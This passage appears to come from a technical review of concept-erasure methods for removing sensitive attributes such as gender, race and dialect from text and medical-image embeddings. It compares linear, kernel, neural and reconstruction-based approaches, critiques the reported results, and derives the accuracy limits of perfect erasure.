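After LEACE, the average conditional AUC was between 0.860 and 0.900 for the four embedding models. At least 91% of the original conditional leakage, measured as the AUC above 0.5, remained. The formula for the loss caused by equal group means uses only measurements from before erasure. It explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs in the loss it was meant to predict, which comes from comparing images that differ in both labels.

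He and colleagues did not confirm one of their main hypotheses, that TC-LEACE would reduce this loss for linear models on average across all 85 pairs. The loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but the reduction was not statistically significant after correction for the twelve tests they ran, which raised the $p$-values from 0.014–0.039 to 0.056–0.109.

The likely reason is that most pairs had only a weak association, which left TC-LEACE little to improve. Among the third of pairs with the strongest associations, it removed about two thirds of the loss. Among the third with the weakest, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it can delete two directions instead of one. The results clearly supported the companion hypothesis that TC-LEACE would not increase conditional leakage by more than the margin. TC-LEACE's conditional AUC was 0.004 to 0.009 lower than LEACE's.

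Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found a larger loss of accuracy when the removed attribute was more strongly associated with the task label. They used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the task is to recognise the type of bird and the attribute to remove is the background. In the training data, 95% of the birds have the background that matches their type. LEACE lowered accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 56.5% to 13.7%, and SPLINCE gave the same result.

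Their remedy is to first train a small neural network that makes the embedding's information about the bird less dependent on its information about the background, then apply LEACE. This raised the worst accuracy to 74.5%. The incompatibility result still applies, because LEACE equalises the average embeddings for the two backgrounds in the training data and the type of bird remains linearly detectable. A linear probe must therefore be able to detect the background within at least one type of bird.

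### Choosing between overall and conditional removal

Removing the overall difference is appropriate if the goal is demographic parity. TC-LEACE would keep part of that difference. It corresponds instead to equality of odds, although it equalises only average scores within each outcome.

The choice therefore depends on whether the association between the attribute and the task label is legitimate. Patients with a collapsed lung receive more chest tubes, and there is no reason to remove that association from a diagnostic model. The same argument applies to diseases that are more common in one sex or racial group. Removing the overall difference from medical embeddings would suppress real differences in prevalence and could make typical cases harder to detect.

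However, conditional removal depends on accurate task labels. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, the recorded diagnoses will understate how common it is in that group, and TC-LEACE will preserve the resulting difference as if it were legitimate. For the same reason, someone who believes that the gap in re-arrest rates mostly reflects biased policing should not use an erasure method that preserves it.

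Conditional removal also requires the hospital to decide what the embeddings will be used for. TC-LEACE protects one attribute for one task, so its guarantee does not extend to patients grouped by a different diagnosis. A hospital that plans to support several tasks would need to check conditional leakage for each. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) includes such an analysis, testing whether chest X-ray embeddings still encode sex, age and race within individual diagnosis groups.

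LEACE is the simpler choice if the attribute and the task are only weakly associated. It then reduces accuracy only slightly, and fitting it doesn't require diagnosis labels or enough patients in every combination of diagnosis and attribute.

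## Projecting in a nonlinear feature space

After linear erasure, neural networks could still predict from chest X-ray embeddings which patients were women and which had a chest tube. One response is to keep the linear projection but first replace each person's features with a longer list of nonlinear functions of them. If the product of two features reveals the group and is on the list, a linear projection can act on it. Aliverti and colleagues proposed a small version of this, adding products of columns to the data. However, a 768-number embedding has almost 300,000 pairwise products, and the group may depend on something more complicated than a product.

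Kernels avoid writing the list out. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two people and equals the inner product of their nonlinear feature lists. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\gamma^2}\Big),$$

whose feature list is infinitely long. The width $\gamma$ sets how close two people must be to count as similar. R-LACE and SAL both have kernel versions, called KCE and kSAL.

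### Group means of random cosines

Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, use a finite approximation called random Fourier features. Each new feature is a cosine,

$$\phi_j(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac2M}\,\cos(\omega_j^Tx+b_j),\qquad j=1,\dots,M,$$

with a random direction $\omega_j$ and a random shift $b_j$. The inner product of two people's cosines approximates the Gaussian kernel, and the approximation improves as $M$ grows. Mogharabin and colleagues tried values of $M$ from 128 to 1,024.

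The rest of the simplest version is familiar. KINDER keeps a running average $m_z$ of the cosines in each group, which it updates with every batch of data:

$$m_z\leftarrow(1-\rho)\,m_z+\rho\,\bar\phi_z .$$

Here $\bar\phi_z$ is the group's average in the current batch and $\rho$ sets how fast old batches fade. Running averages are useful because the network that produces the representation may itself still be training. KINDER subtracts the overall average from each $m_z$, takes an SVD of the resulting matrix, and deletes the leading directions $U$:

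$$r(x)=(I-UU^T)\,\phi(x).$$

Fitting $U$ takes group labels but applying it does not. With two groups, this is mean projection on cosines instead of the original features.

In the four-person example, features 2 and 3 had equal means in both groups after the first projection, but their product revealed each person's group. To illustrate the effect of the change, the table shows four cosines applied to these features, with numbers chosen for convenience rather than at random and the scale factor omitted.

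| Person | $Z$ | $\cos(x_2+2x_3)$ | $\cos(x_2-2x_3)$ | $\cos(x_2+\pi/2)$ | $\cos(x_3+\pi/2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.42 | 1 | −0.84 | −0.48 |
| B | 1 | −0.42 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −0.42 | −0.84 | 0.48 |
| D | −1 | 1 | −0.42 | 0.84 | −0.48 |

The first two cosines have different means in the two groups. Removing that difference sets both to 0.29 for all four people. The last two cosines average zero in each group, so they don't change. But their product is 0.40 for A and B and −0.40 for C and D, which still reveals the group.

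The projection therefore stops models that are linear in the cosines, including those that are nonlinear in the original features, but not a model that multiplies cosines. Adding more cosines would not by itself help, because with two groups the projection deletes only one direction, however many cosines there are. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, make the same objection to KCE and kSAL, which is that linear erasure in a kernel's feature space protects only against linear attackers in that space.

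KINDER's second order also compares the groups' covariance matrices and deletes every direction in which they differ. Orders three to five do something similar with samples of higher moments. These orders can delete more than is needed to hide the group. For example, features 2 and 3 have a covariance of 0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other. If the second order were applied directly to these features, it would delete both, although deleting either one would be enough.

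### What the theorems require

The strongest theorem in the KINDER paper assumes an affine model of group differences. Each person has a hidden vector $W$ that is independent of the group, and the group determines only how $W$ turns into the representation:

$$X=A_ZW+b_Z .$$

The representations of two people with the same $W$ but different groups $g$ and $h$ then differ by $(A_g-A_h)W+(b_g-b_h)$. Deleting all the directions these differences can take leaves a representation fully independent of the group, and deleting fewer directions would not make the groups' maps agree.

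Features 2 and 3 fit this model. Let $W$ be feature 2. Feature 3 is then $0.5W$ in one group and $-0.5W$ in the other, so applying the theorem means deleting feature 3. The remaining feature 2 reveals nothing about the group. But KINDER doesn't estimate $A_Z$ or compute these directions, and comparing the group means of features 2 and 3 would reveal nothing to delete.

A second theorem covers what KINDER does compute. If the averages are exact and the projection removes every direction in which they differ, the chosen statistics are equal across groups afterwards. This is true by construction and does not guarantee that other statistics are equal. Full independence follows only if the chosen statistics determine the whole distribution of the cleaned features, as means and covariances do for Gaussian data. But cosines are bounded, so they cannot be exactly Gaussian.

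Without those conditions, the first-order guarantee is linear guardedness in a different feature space. Full independence carries over to any function of the cleaned features, but equal means do not, as the product of the last two cosines shows. The claim in the paper's summary table that the first-order guarantee carries over to any such function is therefore too strong.

The paper measures the remaining dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between the kernel features of the representation and those of the label. With linear kernels, HSIC is $\|\Sigma_{XZ}\|_F^2$, the quantity that linear erasure sets to zero. With Gaussian kernels, it is zero only if the representation and the label are independent. For features 2 and 3 of the small table, HSIC is 0 with linear kernels and 0.085 with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 on the features.

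On tweets from the Moji dataset, where the attribute is dialect, Mogharabin and colleagues found that the first order left 97.5% of the HSIC of the unprojected cosines, the second 69% and the third 43%. The gap between group means was still 99.8% of its original size after the first order, even though the first order only equalises the means. If that gap is the distance between the two means, it should have been close to zero, so the running averages may have been poor estimates of the true means. The paper reports no nonlinear probe trained to recover the attribute from the cleaned features.

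### How much do the extra features contribute?

The main results for text use frozen BERT embeddings. The gaps are differences in true positive rate between groups, in percentage points, and are given both for the worst class and as a root mean square over classes.

| | Accuracy | Worst-class gap | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios, BERT | 80.9% | 47.3 | 16.2 |
| Same, LEACE | 80.7% | 45.2 | 14.5 |
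| Same, KINDER | 81.9% | 41.5 | 15.2 |
| Moji, BERT | 80.1% | 25.6 | 17.5 |
| Same, LEACE | 79.9% | 26.3 | 18.6 |
| Same, KINDER | 79.2% | 16.7 | 14.1 |

KINDER has the smallest worst-class gap on both datasets, but LEACE has a smaller RMS gap on Bias in Bios. KINDER's worst-class advantage on that dataset also disappeared when the researchers averaged three training runs. The gap was then 48.0 with KINDER, 47.9 with LEACE and 46.6 with INLP. KINDER was still more accurate than unmodified BERT, at 82.1% against 80.1%.

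The increase in accuracy after erasure is surprising because deleting information cannot, in principle, make professions easier to predict. The increase probably comes from using cosines as features. A linear classifier trained on them is a nonlinear classifier of the original embedding, so it can find patterns that the linear classifiers in the other rows cannot. Training a classifier on the same cosines without any projection would settle this, but the paper doesn't include that test.

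Mogharabin and colleagues note that SAL and first-order KINDER delete the same directions when they start from the same features and use matching settings, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of KINDER's cosine features. On Bias in Bios, their worst-class gaps were practically identical (47.8 points for both), and SAL had the slightly smaller RMS gap. KINDER's accuracy was 82.0%, against 79.1% for SAL. The cosines therefore seem to have improved accuracy on this dataset but not fairness. However, the researchers tuned the kernel width and the number of cosines for the best task performance on validation data, which gave KINDER more chances to improve than a method with one setting.

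The Moji result is more promising because the gap fell by 9 points while accuracy fell by only 1 point. But the additional three-run tests did not cover Moji.

### A replaced classifier on hospital records

KINDER can also be inserted between a network's encoder and its prediction layers during training. Mogharabin and colleagues tested this on MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records, by predicting which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Trained end to end, the network had an accuracy of 92.0% with KINDER and 91.9% without it. When they replaced the final layers of the KINDER network with a new linear classifier, accuracy fell to 80.6%. INLP and LEACE, which also used a new classifier, had accuracies of 79.5% and 78.3%.

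They conclude that replacing the original classifier can severely limit performance, but the F1 scores suggest a milder explanation, that the two models mostly use different cut-offs. F1 combines the share of deaths that a model predicts with the share of its alarms that are correct, and it was nearly the same for both versions, at 44.7 and 45.5. About 10% of patients died. At that rate, the replacement classifier caught about 78% of the deaths but wrongly flagged around 17% of all patients, while the end-to-end network caught about 33% of the deaths and wrongly flagged around 1% of patients. Accuracy is a poor measure here because predicting that everyone survives would be about 90% accurate.

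The fairness gain from end-to-end training disappeared when results were averaged over three runs. In the main results, the racial gap, an average of four differences between the best- and worst-treated groups, fell from 23.2 to 15.4 points. Over three runs, the gap averaged 22.1 points with KINDER and 20.6 without it, and KINDER's result varied by about 8 points between runs.

Speed is a clearer strength of first-order KINDER, which took 2.9 seconds to fit on these records, compared with 1.4 for LEACE, 150 for KCE and 172 for INLP.

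### Erasure against nonlinear attackers

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, aims to remove all dependence on the group. It replaces the fixed cosines with a small neural network trained to produce a new representation $R$ with a low HSIC. The objective also rewards dependence on things worth keeping:

$$\min_R\ \operatorname{HSIC}(R,Z)-\tau_x\operatorname{HSIC}(R,X)-\tau_i\operatorname{HSIC}(R,X_i)-\tau_y\operatorname{HSIC}(R,Y).$$

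Here $X$ is the original representation, $X_i$ is the input to the current round, and the weights $\tau$ balance the goals. The last term applies only when task labels are available.

After each round of training, a second step computes random Fourier features of $R$. It keeps the directions that covary most with $X$, $X_i$ and $Y$ among those that have no covariance with $Z$. This is the same constraint as in fair PCA, applied to nonlinear features, and the solution again comes from an eigenvalue problem. The projected features become the input to a new network, and the two steps repeat.

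The repetition matters, because when Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without the second step, gender accuracy on Bias in Bios stopped falling before it reached chance. Tests of erasure can also easily mislead. In one experiment, after a single round with a four-layer network, the neural attackers did no better than chance, but a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw very fine boundaries, recovered gender with about 80% accuracy. Once the second step had reduced the number of dimensions, the neural attackers did about as well as the support vector machine. The first round had left the information in a form on which those networks were hard to train. Akbari and colleagues therefore ran ten attackers of two kinds against every method and reported the result of the most accurate one.

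By that standard, Obliviator reduced recovery of gender and race to about chance. On fine-tuned BERT embeddings, the best earlier method left them recoverable 12 to 14 points above chance.

How much task accuracy is lost depends heavily on how the attribute and the task overlap. The table shows how accurately a classifier could recognise happy and sad tweets as Obliviator removed the author's dialect, a proxy for race. In the skewed data, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones are in African American English.

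| Race recovered | Sentiment accuracy, balanced data | Sentiment accuracy, skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 57.8% |

Protecting against nonlinear attackers lowered performance by less than one point with balanced data, but by almost 15 points with skewed data. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence between race and the representation. But more tweets with the same skew would not remove the problem, because under that skew a representation that reveals sentiment also reveals something about dialect.

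Obliviator takes longest to remove the last traces of a sensitive attribute. On frozen BERT embeddings of Bias in Bios, it took about two and a half minutes to lower gender-prediction accuracy from 99.4% to 60%, and more than five minutes to remove the remaining few points. For fine-tuned embeddings, the whole process took over an hour. There is no proof that Obliviator's training finds the best solution, or even a good one, and Akbari and colleagues list this as an open problem.

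### Reconstruction with the group label

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) objects to using HSIC to measure the information to be preserved. Multiplying $R$ by a small nonzero number loses no information, because the scaling can be reversed, but it can bring $\operatorname{HSIC}(R,X)$ close to zero. Training a network to maximise HSIC may therefore favour features that score highly under the chosen kernel over those that carry the most information. Obliviator normalises its representations, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

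Their alternative is a decoder $d$ that reconstructs the original representation from $R=e(X)$ and the group label:

$$\min_{e,d}\ \mathbb E\,\|X-d(e(X),Z)\|^2+\lambda\operatorname{HSIC}(e(X),Z).$$

The decoder receives $Z$ as an input, so the encoder does not need to store it in $R$. $R$ must carry everything else needed for reconstruction. Edwards and Storkey's method also has a decoder, but it uses an adversary instead of HSIC. After training, the encoder $e$ does not need sensitive-attribute labels. Giving the decoder a different label produces a version of the representation for another group.

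Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and $R$ is independent of $Z$, no other representation computed from $X$ and independent of $Z$ contains more information about $X$. They assume that $X=f(U,Z)$, where $U$ is everything about the person except the group $Z$ and is independent of $Z$. They also assume that different combinations of $U$ and $Z$ always produce different representations, so $X$ determines the group exactly. This nearly holds for gender in Bias in Bios but not for dialect in tweets. The theorem doesn't show that training achieves perfect reconstruction and independence.

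$U$ and $Z$ are not independent when, for example, profession and gender are associated. In simulations that varied the strength of such an association, the sensitive attribute stayed hidden at every strength. Features unrelated to it could still be recovered almost fully, while the one related feature became gradually harder to recover as the association strengthened.

On BERT embeddings of Bias in Bios, the method kept about 74% accuracy for profession with gender accuracy at about 56%, close to the 54% from always guessing "male". At the same level of leakage, Obliviator kept 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. The method itself used no profession labels. It was also ahead on embeddings from three other language models:

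| Model | Gender recovered | Profession accuracy, reconstruction | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

These differences are large, but Simai and colleagues reported the best of five runs for every method, and they chose the best run using the same accuracies that they plotted. Their main comparison also relied on neural attackers, the kind that at first failed to detect the gender information in the test by Akbari and colleagues. A 500-epoch run on the BERT embeddings took about nine minutes, compared with 25 minutes for fifteen rounds of Obliviator without task labels.

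### The limits of perfect erasure

Better training can only go so far. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues studied the limits of perfect concept erasure in a 2025 paper of nearly that name, using information theory. The entropy $H(X)$ is the amount of information in $X$, measured in bits, and the mutual information $I(X;R)$ is the amount that $R$ reveals about $X$. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. If $R$ is independent of the group, then

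$$I(X;R)\le I(X,Z;R)=I(Z;R)+I(X;R\mid Z)=I(X;R\mid Z)\le H(X\mid Z).$$

The right side equals $H(X)-I(X;Z)$. In plain terms, perfect erasure must destroy at least as much information as the representation contains about the group.

In the small table, the four combinations of features 2 and 3 are equally likely, so $X$ contains two bits of information. $X$ determines the group, which is one bit, so at most one bit can remain after the group information is removed. Keeping feature 2 and deleting feature 3 reaches this limit, as does the perfect reconstruction in Simai and colleagues' theorem.

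Losing one bit can matter even in an embedding with hundreds of numbers, because the task may need that bit. The same argument with $Y$ in place of $X$ gives $I(Y;R)\le H(Y\mid Z)$. If the task label is a copy of the group label, the right side is zero, so $R$ contains no information about the task label.

The effect on accuracy is easier to picture. Take two groups of equal size in which shares $a$ and $b$ have a positive task label. A prediction independent of the group is positive for the same share $r$ of both. It must be wrong for at least $|a-r|$ of the first group and $|b-r|$ of the second, so its accuracy cannot exceed

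$$1-\tfrac12|a-b| .$$

With shares of 80% and 20%, the ceiling is 70%, however good the representation.

This gives a simple check on KINDER's Moji result. According to the paper, the two dialects are equally common, and 90% of the tweets in one dialect share a sentiment that only 10% in the other have. Predictions independent of dialect could be at most 60% accurate on such tweets, but KINDER's accuracy was 79.2%. Unless the test tweets were more evenly mixed, its predictions must still have depended strongly on dialect. Mogharabin and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of perfect erasure apply to KINDER.

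### Correcting the output of a nonlinear model

The methods so far change the features to protect against unknown models. When the model is known, we can correct its predictions instead. For logistic regression, residualization equalises the groups' average scores but not their average probabilities, as the four-person example showed, because the conversion from score to probability is nonlinear.

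Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities*, impose the condition after the last step. They take the model's predictions $\hat y$ and try to explain them from the protected attributes, using a second model with the same output function $h$:

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_\beta\ \sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(\hat y_i,\,h(\beta_0+\beta^Tz_i)\big).$$

The correction succeeds if $\hat\beta=0$, so that the attributes explain nothing. For logistic regression, setting the derivative of the loss to zero at $\beta=0$ gives

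$$\sum_{i=1}^n(z_i-\bar z)\,\hat y_i=0 .$$

The predicted probabilities must therefore have zero covariance with the attribute. For two groups, this means the same average predicted risk.

The condition restricts the model's weights rather than the features. In the four-person example, a logistic regression with a nonzero intercept gives both groups the same average probability only if it ignores feature 2 or feature 3. A standard algorithm fits such models by solving a series of weighted linear regressions. Rügamer and colleagues derive their correction from the last regression, where the model is approximately linear. They extend it to neural network layers, including those with the common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero.

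They compared the two forms on shared chest X-ray embeddings, with pleural effusion as the diagnosis. The table shows the estimated influence of each attribute on the model's predictions.

| | Male sex | Age | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.064 | 2.237 | −0.483 | −0.050 |
| Classical | 0.014 | 0.453 | −0.117 | −0.015 |
| Generalized | 0.001 | −0.011 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Classical residualization removed about 80% of the influence of age and 76% of the influence of being Black, but both influences remained statistically significant. After the generalized form, no attribute had a significant influence. Weber and colleagues had found effects of exactly zero after classical residualization, but they measured effects on the odds, which depend on the linear score.

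Even when groups have equal averages, the share of patients above a cut-off can differ between them. The guarantee also covers only the model that received the correction. A hospital that shares embeddings would have to give every recipient the patients' age, sex and race, and rely on each recipient to apply the correction when fitting a model.
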